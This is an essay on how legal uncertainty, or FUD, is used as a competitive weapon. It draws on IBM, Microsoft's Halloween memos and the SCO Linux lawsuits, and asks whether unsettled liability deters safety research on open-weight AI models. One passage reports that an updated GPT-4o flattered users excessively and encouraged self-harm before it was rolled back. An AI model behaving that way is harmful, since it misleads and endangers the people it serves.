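# Legal uncertainty as a competitive weapon and its effects on open-weight AI safety research

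## What FUD, open weights and legal liability mean

FUD, short for fear, uncertainty and doubt, means discouraging people from using a rival's product through vague or unresolved warnings about it. The warnings can be about the product's quality, the rival's chances of staying in business, or the law. A legal warning can work even if no court rules on it. A customer who hears that a program may infringe someone's patents has a reason to wait, and the rival loses a sale when they do, even if the patents turn out to be worthless.

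Developers of open-source software, which anyone may use, study, change and share under its licence, have complained of such warnings since the 1990s, most loudly after the software company SCO sued IBM in 2003 over the open-source operating system Linux. Some AI developers now publish their models in a similar way. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and safety researchers outside the large companies use such models because they can examine their internal workings. The law on who pays when one of these models causes harm is unsettled. The history of open-source software may help show whether that uncertainty keeps researchers away from the largest models, and which researchers it deters.

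### Where the term comes from

Gene Amdahl led the design of IBM's System/360 computers and left the company in 1970 to found a maker of IBM-compatible mainframes, according to the catalogue entry for the Computer History Museum's *Amdahl, Gene oral history*. The Jargon File's *FUD* entry, part of a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, credits him with the definition: FUD was what IBM's sales people instilled in customers who were considering an Amdahl machine. (The three words are older as a phrase, and turn up together in print by the 1920s.)

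Amdahl Corporation shipped its first computer in June 1975. It was fifty percent faster than IBM's and at least a million dollars cheaper, according to *Amdahl Update* (1985), an anniversary issue of the company's staff magazine. It was still hard to sell. "People were afraid to buy anything but IBM," one salesman recalled. A support engineer said that a manager who bought the cheaper machine would be a hero if it worked but might lose his job if the supplier folded. IBM's salesmen knew this and would remind customers that no one was ever fired for buying IBM, according to *Keeping computing's FUD factor at bay*, a 1998 column in The Christian Science Monitor.

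These are a company's recollections of years it is proud of, and the magazine never uses the word FUD. They also suggest that the customers' doubts had some basis, since Amdahl was a startup and could fail. Massachusetts Mutual Life Insurance, an early customer, worried about this but calculated that it would come out ahead even if the machine were worth nothing after four years. A vague legal threat is harder to include in such a calculation.

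Amdahl was still using the term years later, when he called FUD IBM's trump card in a conference speech, according to Tech Monitor. He used it to describe a competitor's conduct, and people still use it mostly as an accusation.

After 1990 people increasingly accused Microsoft of FUD, and the Jargon File's definition widened to any disinformation "used as a competitive weapon". Disinformation implies falsehood, but *FUD* (Florêncio, Herley and Shostack, 2016), an essay written at Microsoft on exaggerated claims about computer crime, describes FUD as impossible to disprove because it makes "no clear claim that can be checked". That description fits legal threats better. A company that announces that a rival's program infringes some of its patents may be telling the truth, but nobody else can find out as long as the company does not name the patents.

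### Open-source software and who answers for it

Linux is the standard example of open-source development. Linus Torvalds built it with a worldwide network of volunteers, and anyone can download the source, fix a bug or add a feature. In a typical project, someone submits a change, and the maintainers of that part of the code accept or refuse it. Accepted changes go into the copy that everyone downloads. Over the years hundreds or thousands of people may contribute, some on their own time and others for employers who may own what they write.

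Suppose a company then publicly claims to own part of the code. The buyer of a proprietary program would contact the seller, whose contract may contain an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. A user who downloaded a free copy may have nobody to contact, because the project itself has no seller, although some firms sell supported versions and take over part of that role. The common open-source licences disclaim any warranty, and no single contributor can vouch for every line. The user is also running the disputed code, so could be sued.

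Openness also helps the defence. Because the code is public, a claimant who believes someone copied its work can identify the exact lines, and has to explain why if it declines to. Once the lines are identified, the project can remove or rewrite them.

### What an open-weight release contains

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, which determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its developer's permission or knowledge. They can also fine-tune it, or train it further to change its behaviour. Users of a closed model send their questions to the developer's servers and never hold the weights.

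Open-weight models vary in how open they are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that people loosely call these models "open source" although most releases include neither the training data nor the training pipeline. Without these, a researcher can study the finished model but cannot retrace how it was made. Some releases also lack an open-source licence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2, a downloadable model whose licence departs from the accepted criteria for open-source software. Developers can also publish weights with thin documentation or behind a gated licence, according to *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

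A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. After OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI does not have that option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

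Responsibility for open-weight models becomes unclear at a different stage than it does for software. A large open-weight model usually has one identifiable developer, but after its release other people fine-tune it, combine it with other tools and pass on the result, often across borders. A researcher who publishes a modified version joins this chain. Casper and colleagues observe that such long chains make it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

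### Why interpretability research needs the weights

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. It depends on white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer). With black-box access, a researcher can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

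Two common methods show why outputs are not enough. *Position* (2026), a paper on how little behavioural testing can establish about safety, defines both in its glossary. One is the linear probe. To find out whether a model internally registers that a statement is false, a researcher could run the model on many true and false statements and record the activations at some layer as a vector *h* for each statement. The researcher would then fit a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for the false statements and negative for the true ones. If the rule also works on statements it was not fitted to, the activations carry information about truth, though the model may not use it.

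Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information at a particular site in its network. A researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a question about the capital of France and one about the capital of Italy, copies the activations at that site from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the site helps produce the answer. Researchers need to read the model's internals to use a probe and overwrite them to patch, and an ordinary chat window or programming interface doesn't let them do either.

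Developers could grant such access without publishing anything. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes evaluators working through controlled interfaces or on the developer's premises, which reduces the risk that someone reconstructs and leaks the weights. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and a few non-profit groups in pilot projects, have already had deeper access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to model internals "currently highly limited", and outsiders get it only at the developer's discretion. For everyone else, a downloadable model is the practical route. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, as having made independent safety research possible on a nearly state-of-the-art model.

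Looking inside a model may add little to an audit, which checks the model against some standard. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that auditors with deeper access did only marginally better than auditors without it, except where the developer might be manipulating the results. Access became much more important in those cases, because faking many layers of activations is harder than altering an answer. The experiments did not go as far as giving auditors the weights. They also covered only audits, but a researcher who wants to know how a model arrives at its answers cannot begin without the internals.

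Researchers may also have a model's weights but be unable to use them. The largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, need far more hardware than most university groups own.

### Four legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. If a developer skips a safety test that any careful developer would have run, and its model then harms someone, that person might sue the developer for negligence.

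Product liability is legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product. In some legal systems, the injured person has to prove the defect and the harm but not the maker's fault, so the maker may be liable even if it was careful.

An indemnity, like the software seller's above, moves a legal loss from one party to another. It doesn't change the strength of the legal claim, and it protects the recipient only to the extent that the provider can pay.

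A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because they fear legal trouble. Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996) defines the verb "chill" as to discourage, especially "through fear of penalty". The idea comes mostly from free speech law. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2025) lists vague or overbroad laws and disproportionate penalties among the causes. It also says that private actors can cause the effect and that academics are among the people silenced.

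Chilling effects are hard to prove because the evidence is what people did not do. *Chilling Effect* (Askin, 2009) describes a 1972 case in which American political activists sued over the army's files on protesters. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit by five votes to four, partly because it reasoned that people willing to sue in public were obviously not chilled. Surveys of researchers' legal fears have a similar problem, since the most frightened researchers may have left the field or prefer not to answer.

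### Telling FUD from a legal claim or a sincere warning

Companies have every right to enforce their patents and copyrights, and people who think a technology dangerous ought to say so. Three questions help to separate such cases from a FUD campaign:

1. Is the claim specific enough to check?
2. Does the claimant try to have it settled?
3. Who gains while it stays unsettled?

Vermont legislators tried to define specificity in a 2013 law, *Bad Faith Assertions of Patent Infringement*, which lists what courts may treat as evidence of bad faith. One example is a demand letter that omits the patent number, the owner's name and address, or the facts about how the target's product infringes. Failing to supply these details within a reasonable time after the target asks for them is further evidence of bad faith, while supplying them counts in the sender's favour. The law also protects a company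 whose customers have received the letters, and an open-source project is in the same position when someone threatens its users.

It is harder to tell whether a claimant wants the legal question settled, because a lawsuit can be an honest attempt to get an answer or a way of prolonging the doubt. The US Supreme Court addressed this distinction in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures Industries* (1993). Eight film studios had sued a hotel operator for renting videodiscs to its guests, and lost. The hotel operator argued that the suit was a sham meant to hobble a competitor, which would have exposed the studios to antitrust liability. The Court disagreed and set a two-step test. The lawsuit must first be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable litigant could expect to win it. A judge may consider whether the claimant was using the legal process itself, rather than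 its outcome, as a weapon against a competitor only if the suit meets that first condition. The studios' suit did not meet it because the law on videodisc rental was unclear when they sued, so their motives were irrelevant.

The definition of a sham lawsuit is narrow. A company with a barely plausible case can sue, drag out the proceedings and worry its rival's customers for years without meeting it, so a lawful suit may still spread FUD. A claimant who delays suing or loses in court is not necessarily spreading FUD, because litigation is expensive and honest cases can fail. Some warnings cannot be settled by any court. If someone says that a future open-weight model will help terrorists, the nearest equivalent to seeking a verdict is to publish the tests behind the prediction and let others repeat them.

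A warning can benefit a competitor and still be sincere and correct, so asking who gains only tells an investigator where to look. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher whom CSET quotes, complained that lobbyists for large companies were telling governments that AI is dangerous, and that some of those companies would rather not compete with open source. He may be right about the companies, but CSET also quotes the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which argues that some future models may be too dangerous to release openly. Vague warnings can do harm even when they are well meant. Florêncio and colleagues argue that even well-meant exaggeration leads people to waste money and study the wrong problems.

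### Four claims that need separate evidence

The argument that legal uncertainty serves as a competitive weapon and costs the world AI safety research consists of four claims:

- Someone intended to create the uncertainty.
- The uncertainty changed what people did.
- It hit some groups harder than others.
- Safety research was lost as a result.

Intent and effect need separate proof. Internal documents might prove that a company intended to deter a rival's customers, even if those customers kept buying the rival's product. An effect can also occur without intent, as when a legislature drafts a liability law carelessly and deters researchers it never had in mind.

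Legal uncertainty plausibly does more harm to groups with fewer resources. When Vermont's legislators passed their patent law, they found that small companies and nonprofits were especially likely to pay to settle meritless claims because they lacked the resources to investigate them and defend themselves. A university group with no lawyer on call is in a similar position. But the legislators gave this finding as a reason for acting, and nobody had measured the effect. Showing this with data would require comparing groups that faced the same uncertainty but had different means of dealing with it.

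Lost research is the hardest to establish, because someone has to show that a project would have gone ahead under clearer law, and a shortage of computing power can also stop the same project. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. A group that gives up on such a model may also turn to a smaller one and learn most of what it wanted to know. The loss is then whatever the smaller model could not have shown, which depends on how far findings from small models hold for large ones.

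## How an unresolved legal claim changes behaviour in theory

A researcher who drops a project because of a legal threat may be overreacting or may have judged the risk correctly. Economists have described several ways an undecided legal claim can change behaviour. Their theories make different predictions about who will react, how strongly and for how long.

Most of these theories can be applied to one invented example. A university is considering a study of a large open-weight model. The study is worth $200,000 to the university after ordinary costs. A lawsuit over it would cost the university $3 million in legal fees and damages.

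### Expected cost

The simplest calculation multiplies the chance of a loss by its size. If the university knows that the chance of a lawsuit is 1 percent, its expected loss is 0.01 × 3,000,000, or 30,000 dollars. The study is still worth 170,000 dollars after subtracting that loss, so it goes ahead. The university should drop the study only if the chance of a lawsuit exceeds 200,000 ÷ 3,000,000, or about 6.7 percent.

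This assumes that a 1 percent chance of losing 3 million is no worse for the university than a sure loss of 30,000. That may be roughly true of a rich university with hundreds of projects, but not of a small institute that one lawsuit would close.

### When nobody can estimate the chance

Lawyers can rarely give a figure like 1 percent for a new kind of claim, because there are no past cases to count. When nobody can estimate the probability of a loss, the loss is a legal ambiguity rather than a legal risk. Suppose the university's counsel can say only that the chance is between 0.1 and 10 percent. The expected loss is then between 3,000 and 300,000 dollars, so the study's expected value could be anywhere from a gain of 197,000 dollars to a loss of 100,000.

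The university could take the middle of the range, about 5 percent, and go ahead. Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), explained why many sensible people would refuse. He imagined two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black, and the second holds red and black in an unknown ratio. Most people he asked preferred to bet on red from the first urn, which suggests they think red is less likely in the second. But they also preferred the first urn when betting on black, and red and black cannot both have less than a 50 percent chance in the second. These people are avoiding unknown odds, and no single probability can explain their choices. Many stayed with the first urn even when it held only 49 winning balls.

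Ellsberg proposed a rule that fits this behaviour. For each option, a person works out the expected value on their best estimate of the odds (*est*) and the expected value on the worst odds that still seem reasonable (*min*). They then choose the option with the highest score on

ρ × *est* + (1 − ρ) × *min*

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is their confidence in the best estimate. Suppose the university's best estimate is still 1 percent. Then *est* is 170,000 and *min* is −100,000, while refusing the study scores zero. If ρ is ¼, a value Ellsberg used as an illustration, the study scores 42,500 − 75,000 = −32,500 and the university refuses. If ρ is ¾, the study scores 102,500 and goes ahead. The estimated chance of a lawsuit is the same in both cases, so only the university's lack of confidence in it stops the study.

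A claimant can therefore deter users without convincing them that the claim is good, as long as nobody can rule it out. If new evidence lowered the top of counsel's range from 10 to 6 percent, even the worst case would leave the university 20,000 dollars ahead, and the study could start before any court had ruled. But more legal advice could make the university more nervous if a second lawyer disagreed with the first, since Ellsberg notes that ambiguity can be high when information is plentiful but conflicting.

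He collected most of these answers informally, and they were about imaginary prizes of 100 dollars. An institution that faces a large loss and decides by committee may behave differently.

### Waiting for an answer

Some people who hear of a legal claim will postpone their plans until they know more. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied when waiting makes sense for an irreversible investment. Under his rule, an investor commits now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that news will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Possible good news gives no reason to wait, because it would not change the decision to invest.

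Publishing a study is similarly hard to undo. Suppose a court will decide within a year whether such studies are lawful, with a 10 percent chance that it rules against researchers. If it does, a study that the university had already published would have a 10 percent chance of attracting the 3 million dollar lawsuit. Otherwise the chance would be zero. The overall chance is again 1 percent, so the study is worth doing if the university must decide today. If the university can wait, it can cancel the study after a bad ruling, when the expected loss of 300,000 dollars would exceed the study's value by 100,000. A bad ruling has a 10 percent chance, so the option to cancel is worth 10,000 dollars. The university should start now if a year's delay would cost more than that, and otherwise wait.

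McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, modelled a project whose value rises and falls at random. They found that, with plausible figures, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the cost. They also found that investors should wait less if the opportunity might suddenly become worthless. This second finding is relevant to research on AI models, which can be out of date within a year.

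Waiting and ambiguity aversion lead to different predictions about timing. Bernanke points out that uncertainty that nobody expects to shrink soon does not delay investment, since there is nothing to wait for. A lawsuit likely to last ten years should therefore cause little delay, but it could deter an ambiguity-averse university for all ten years.

### Vague standards

The university also has to decide how to carry out the study, for example whether to publish the model it has modified. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, analyses this kind of choice. In its model, people choose how much risk to impose on others without knowing how much a court will allow.

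Let *x* be the level of risk, *B(x)* the benefit to the person who chooses it, *L(x)* the expected harm to others, and *F(x)* the chance that a court finds that level unlawful. If people found liable must pay for all the harm, their expected gain is *B(x)* − *F(x)L(x)*. The best level for society, *x\**, is where a little more risk adds as much harm as benefit. At that level, a little more risk changes the person's own expected gain at the rate

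[1 − *F(x\*)*]*L′(x\*)* − *F′(x\*)L(x\*)*

where the dashes stand for rates of change. The first term encourages too much risk, because the court may let the person off and leave others to bear the extra harm. The second term encourages too much caution, because a riskier choice raises the chance of having to pay for the whole harm, including the part that even careful conduct would have caused. People are too careless if the first term is larger and too cautious if the second is.

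Vague law does not always make people too cautious, but it is most likely to when even a slight breach is expensive. Lawsuits often work this way, because a defendant who only just crossed the line still has to pay lawyers. Calfee and Craswell also show that people can be too cautious even when a court is as likely to be too lenient as too strict.

Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty can leave a firm much worse off even if the firm adjusts its precautions only slightly, because a regulator is now more likely to object to whatever it does. This helps explain why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

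### Insurance, lawyers and having little to lose

The table applies the range of 0.1 to 10 percent to universities in different positions. "Cautious" means going ahead only if the study is worthwhile even at 10 percent.

| Position | Most the university could pay | Expected cost at 0.1% | Expected cost at 10% | Cautious decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 | Refuse |
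| In-house lawyers halve the cost of a suit | 1,500,000 | 1,500 | 150,000 | Go ahead |
| A sponsor's indemnity covers costs above 1 million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | Go ahead |
| Full insurance for a premium of 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 | Go ahead |
| Only 500,000 in assets | 500,000 | 500 | 50,000 | Go ahead |

Insurance helps only if someone will sell it at a reasonable price. An insurer that also cannot estimate the chance might charge as if it were 10 percent, and a premium of 300,000 would end the study. Insurers normally manage risk by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated, but one bad ruling could expose every university they insure to lawsuits. In-house lawyers can also help if they know the field well enough to narrow the range.

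A group with few assets goes ahead despite an unresolved legal claim because it could not pay the full cost of a lawsuit, so anyone it harmed might go without compensation. Expected-cost calculations also understate how much people fear losing everything they own.

In theory, having no lawyers makes an organisation easier to deter, but having few assets makes it harder. This only partly supports the belief of Vermont's legislators that small organisations were especially vulnerable to meritless patent claims. The easiest institution to deter should be one with a lot to lose and nobody on staff who understands the claim.

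### What a competitor could gain

Legal uncertainty can have all these effects without anyone intending them. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains why a dominant company might want to cause them. In predatory pricing, a company cuts its prices to drive a rival out and hopes to recover its losses later. By contrast, a rival whose costs have been raised sells less straight away, so the dominant company can raise its price or win customers even if the rival survives. The dominant company may not need large financial reserves either, since a mandatory product standard, for instance, might shut out rivals at almost no cost to it.

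The tactic is profitable if it raises the price at which the company can sell its current output by more than it raises the company's average cost. For example, if warnings about a rival let the company charge 3 dollars more per copy but add 1 dollar to its cost per copy, it gains 2 dollars on each. It gains nothing if customers won't pay more.

Salop and Scheffman discuss boycotts, wage agreements and advertising but not lawsuits. Their model fits open-source software imperfectly because the rivals in it charge for their products. When a rival gives its product away, a legal claim can impose a cost on the users instead. The university's expected loss of 30,000 dollars works like a price on an AI model that it can download for free. The theory shows that a company could profit from creating such a cost, but it is not evidence that any company did so.

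### Why few lawsuits count as shams

US antitrust law limits what dominant companies may do to rivals, but it generally doesn't apply to petitioning the government, which includes filing lawsuits and lobbying for laws that would hurt a competitor. Sham lawsuits are the exception. To count as a sham under the test in *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures*, a lawsuit must first be objectively baseless.

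That is hard to prove because a claimant needs only a reasonable belief that a court might uphold the claim. The film studios could point to two other federal appeals courts that might have ruled in their favour. The US Supreme Court added that even a claim without precedent can meet this standard. The legal uncertainty that worries users therefore also protects the company that is suing.

The test also makes evidence of motive hard to obtain. The hotel operator asked for more information about the studios' economic reasons for suing, but the Court held that it was not entitled to any because the suit was reasonable. An internal memo about frightening a rival's customers could stay hidden for the same reason.

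An economist might ask instead whether the lawsuit was worth bringing for its own sake. Suppose a company spends $3 million on a suit with a 30 percent chance of winning $5 million. The expected award is $1.5 million, so the suit makes sense only if the company gains in some other way, perhaps by harming its rival. One federal appeals court had used a test of this kind, but the Supreme Court rejected it. Justice Stevens, joined by Justice O'Connor, agreed that the studios should win but thought the majority's definition of a sham was too narrow. He suggested that a suit with some chance of success might still be a sham if the claimant would not have paid for it without its side effects on a competitor.

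Repeated failure doesn't prove a sham either. In a later case before the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, a company called OneLink had made filings that its opponent counted as twenty-four separate petitions. The court was willing to assume that none had won anything meaningful, but it also had to assume that all were objectively reasonable, because the trial judge had examined each one and found it so. Even an opponent who proves a sham must still prove the antitrust violation itself.

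The high bar is justified because a lower one would put companies with honest but doubtful claims at risk of an antitrust suit whenever they went to court. Fewer of them would sue, and more legal questions would stay open.

### When deterrence is useful

Liability is supposed to deter some conduct. Calfee and Craswell give the example of a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. If the railroad has to pay for the fires, it has a reason to fit spark arresters or run fewer trains. Likewise, the prospect of a lawsuit might stop a researcher from publishing a dangerous model, and the public would be better off.

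Caution is useful if the harm it avoids is greater than the value of what people give up, and wasteful if it is smaller. Suppose that publishing the modified model would add 50,000 dollars to the value of the university's study but raise the chance of a lawsuit from 1 to 3 percent. The extra expected cost is 60,000 dollars, so the university keeps the model private. If publication would have caused others 80,000 dollars of expected harm, society is 30,000 dollars better off. If the expected harm was only 10,000 dollars, society has lost 40,000. The university makes the same decision either way, so a count of unpublished models cannot show whether the caution was useful. Researchers would have to estimate the harm, perhaps by checking what happened after other groups published similar models, and ask whether a cheaper precaution would have prevented it.

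Patent and copyright claims are easier to judge in hindsight. If a court finds that the claimant never owned the disputed code, then users who avoided the code did not protect anyone's rights by doing so.

Much of the benefit of research goes to people who never pay for it, so liability can discourage too much research even when the law is clear and damages match the harm. Suppose a safety study is worth $200,000 to the university and another $200,000 to everyone else, and its expected harm is $300,000. A university that had to pay for the harm would not run the study, although society would gain a net $100,000 from it.

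### What the theories predict

Legal uncertainty should most affect users with a lot to lose. A bank, for example, should be more reluctant than a hobbyist to run software whose ownership is in dispute. The uncertainty should also affect work close to the disputed technology more than other work. If unrelated projects slow down just as much, the cause is probably something else, such as a recession or a shortage of computing power.

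The effect should shrink when someone offers a credible indemnity. If it doesn't, users may doubt that the provider can pay, or they may fear things that money does not cover, such as years of giving evidence. Comparing users who are offered an indemnity with users who aren't could mislead, because companies have most reason to offer indemnities where customers are already worried. Comparing the same users before and after the offer is better.

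The effect should also fade as courts settle the claims, unless they rule against the users. People who were only waiting for a ruling should return soon after it. Ambiguity-averse users might return earlier, once preliminary decisions make the worst outcome look less likely. Vague standards may change how people carry out projects without changing the number of projects. For example, researchers may publish a study without releasing the modified model. Studies of open-source projects after lawsuits and patent pledges mostly counted activity, so they could miss such changes.

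## Court records and internal documents on campaigns against open-source software

In theory, a company can profit by making a free rival legally risky to use. Documents from three disputes, all involving Microsoft in some way, help show whether any company tried this. The disputes concern strategy memos that leaked from Microsoft in 1998, SCO's lawsuits over Linux between 2003 and 2021, and public claims that Linux infringed hundreds of patents.

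### Microsoft's leaked memos

In October 1998 someone leaked a confidential Microsoft memo to Eric Raymond, a programmer and well-known advocate of open source, who added comments over the Halloween weekend and released it to the press. The memo, *Halloween Document I* (1998) by Vinod Valloppillil of Microsoft, assessed open-source software as a threat to the company's business. Raymond writes in *The Halloween Documents*, his index to the series, that two people sent him a second memo within days. That memo, *Halloween II* (1998) by Valloppillil and his colleague Josh Cohen, dealt with Linux.

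Microsoft confirmed that the first memo was genuine but described it as an engineering study that did not define company policy. Raymond suspected that top management was behind it. On the last page, Valloppillil thanks Jim Allchin, a senior Windows executive, and notes that he printed copies for "PaulMa review", probably meaning Paul Maritz, another senior executive. People near the top may well have read the memo, but it doesn't show that they took its advice.

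Valloppillil called a product credible in the long term "if FUD tactics can not be used to combat it", and he thought open-source software met this standard because copies of the source code are everywhere. He considered Apache, an open-source web server, far less likely to disappear than a commercial product such as the word processor WordPerfect. One business that ran its online shop on Apache had said it could assign one or two of its own developers to maintain the program indefinitely.

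This argument covers only the fear that a supplier will go out of business, which IBM's salesmen had exploited against Amdahl. Valloppillil saw that a project with no company behind it cannot fail in that way. He didn't discuss whether a legal threat might work better, though he came close when he listed the weaknesses of open source and asked, "Who do you sue if the next version of Linux breaks some commitment?" Raymond replied by asking whether anyone had ever recovered money from Microsoft for its own broken commitments.

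*Halloween II* mentions legal action more directly in one sentence near its end. Valloppillil and Cohen predicted that Linux developers would copy the best features of Windows NT, Microsoft's system for servers, and then wrote: "The effect of patents and copyright in combatting Linux remains to be investigated." Tech Monitor took this to mean that Linux might be open to a lawsuit. It could also be an ordinary remark by employees who expected a rival to copy their work. Either way, two people at Microsoft had thought of using patents against Linux by August 1998 and did not yet know whether it would work.

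Most of the memos' advice was technical. Linux and Apache had spread partly because computers on the internet communicate through simple public rules, called protocols, that any programmer can implement. Valloppillil suggested that Microsoft extend these protocols and develop new ones to "deny OSS [open-source software] projects entry into the market." Raymond considered this the most dangerous tactic in the memo. The resulting incompatibility would raise rivals' costs, as Salop and Scheffman described, without Microsoft having to create doubt among customers.

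Microsoft's analysts also praised Linux more than the company did in public. They called it a "best-of-breed UNIX" that customers trusted for critical work, and one of them found that simple web pages appeared at least 30 to 40 percent faster under Linux than under NT on the same machine. According to Raymond, Microsoft's public statements until then had been dismissive. A company's warnings about a rival's quality look less sincere when its own analysts privately admire the rival's product, although the people who made the public statements may have disagreed with the analysts.

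Valloppillil and Cohen also noted that the computer makers Compaq and Dell could push for lower Windows prices merely by credibly threatening to adopt Linux. By the same reasoning, anything that made Linux look unsafe would have strengthened Microsoft's position in those negotiations, even if neither computer maker ever sold a Linux machine.

The three questions for recognising FUD are hard to apply to the memos because the memos contain no claim against anyone. They identify no patent that Linux infringes, so there was no allegation for anyone to check or for a court to settle. Microsoft would have gained from a weaker Linux, but any company that writes a memo about a competitor would gain if that competitor were weaker. The memos are better evidence of how some employees reasoned than of a campaign. Microsoft later studied which arguments against open source worked on customers, however,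 in a 2001 opinion survey.

### How SCO came to sue IBM

The SCO litigation involved Unix, an operating system that AT&T developed in the late 1960s and licensed to many other companies. AT&T sold its Unix assets to Novell in 1993. Novell sold the Unix business to the Santa Cruz Operation in 1995, and Santa Cruz sold it to Caldera, a Linux company in Utah, in 2001. Caldera then renamed itself The SCO Group.

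In 1998, before that last sale, Santa Cruz and IBM had agreed to build a new version of Unix for a forthcoming Intel chip. They called the work Project Monterey, and each contributed some of its own code. The chip was late, customers lost interest, and IBM put more and more effort into Linux. It ended the agreement in June 2001.

The federal appeals court ruling in *The SCO Group, Inc. v. International Business Machines Corporation* (10th Cir. 2018) sets out SCO's account of its Linux licensing plan. SCO's Unix revenue had fallen by 74 percent between 2000 and 2002 as customers moved to Linux. In late 2002 SCO examined Linux, concluded that Linux users were running SCO's technology, and decided to sell them licences. It presented the plan to Oracle, Intel and Computer Associates, which all responded favourably.

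IBM described the same events as a failing company's attempt to win through litigation what it could not win in the market. IBM's *Brief of Defendant-Appellee International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) argued that SCO had set out to create fear, uncertainty and doubt about operating systems that ran much of the world economy, and pointed out that SCO's business had been in trouble since at least 1999. Both accounts come from parties to the case, and they are partly compatible, since a company in decline may also believe that someone has taken its property.

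SCO announced its licensing plan in January 2003. Its chief executive, Darl McBride, said that an IBM executive, Karen Smith, told him the next day that the plan would "kill Linux". She allegedly threatened to cut off IBM's business with SCO and to encourage others to do the same. A Hewlett-Packard executive testified that Smith had told him she would suggest that Hewlett-Packard withdraw too.

### Letters, licences and more lawsuits

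SCO sued IBM on March 6, 2003, for $1 billion. It accused IBM of breaking its Unix licences and giving away SCO's secrets to strengthen Linux, and later added a copyright infringement claim. It raised its demand to $3 billion and then $5 billion, as Pinsent Masons' *Mixed results for SCO in IBM and Novell actions* recounts.

In May 2003 SCO wrote to about 1,500 large companies, warning that they could be liable for using Linux. IBM was among the recipients, according to Linux Today's *The GPL Pickle SCO Is In*. In July SCO announced a licence that would protect Linux users from a lawsuit, at $699 for a computer with one processor. A company with 100 such servers would have paid $69,900 for software it had downloaded for free. SCO later threatened to raise the price.

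In August 2003, Red Hat, the largest seller of Linux, sued SCO without waiting to be sued. It asked a federal court in Delaware to declare that Red Hat had infringed none of SCO's copyrights and to order SCO to stop its campaign. The judge refused to dismiss the case, as SCO had asked, but in 2004 she put it on hold until SCO's case against IBM was over, so Red Hat's customers did not get an answer about infringement either.

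In March 2004 SCO sued two large companies on the same day. It accused AutoZone, a chain of car-parts shops, of infringing its copyrights by using Linux. The judge put that case on hold as well. SCO sued the carmaker DaimlerChrysler, which had once licensed Unix, for not replying to a request to certify how it was using the software. DaimlerChrysler then certified that it had not used Unix for years. According to SCL's *The SCO Open Source Litigation Saga*, the court rejected most of SCO's claims and left open only whether DaimlerChrysler had replied too late. The parties agreed to end the case that December.

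### How much code SCO showed

SCO said publicly that it controlled more than a million lines of code in Linux. This claim was much broader than an accusation of copying Unix, because SCO believed its contracts also gave it control over code that IBM had written for its own version of Unix and later contributed to Linux.

SCO at first showed its examples of alleged copying only to people who signed a confidentiality agreement. It showed some openly at a conference in August 2003, and open-source programmers quickly rebutted most of those. One example did contain old Unix code, which the computer maker SGI had contributed to Linux. The Linux maintainers had already removed that code because it duplicated functions elsewhere in Linux.

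SCO also had trouble producing evidence in court. In February 2005, Judge Dale Kimball declined to rule for IBM at that stage, but he called it "astonishing" that SCO had offered no competent evidence of infringement after so many public accusations, eWeek's *Judge Says SCOs IBM Case Lacks Evidence* (2005) reported. SCO eventually listed 294 examples of alleged misuse, and IBM asked the court to throw out 198 of them because SCO had not identified the versions or line numbers of the code, according to eWeek. A magistrate judge excluded most of the disputed examples in June 2006. Kimball upheld the decision and found that SCO had deliberately disobeyed orders to disclose its evidence, according to Pinsent Masons' *SCO's Linux lawsuit gutted by judge*.

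At a hearing in March 2007, IBM's lawyer David Marriott said that SCO's case against Linux had come down to 326 lines of code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. He argued that copyright did not protect most of them because they were comments, header files (lists of names and formats that programs share) and similar material (The Register, 2007).

SCO rejected this count in slides for the court. It objected that IBM had asked for a ruling on all its Linux activities but counted only lines inside the kernel. SCO's other allegations included copying in the code that handles a common format for runnable programs. It also argued that Linux had copied the overall structure of Unix, including its selection and arrangement of system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system. Courts sometimes protect a program's structure as well as its exact wording, so a count of identical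 lines may understate a copyright claim.

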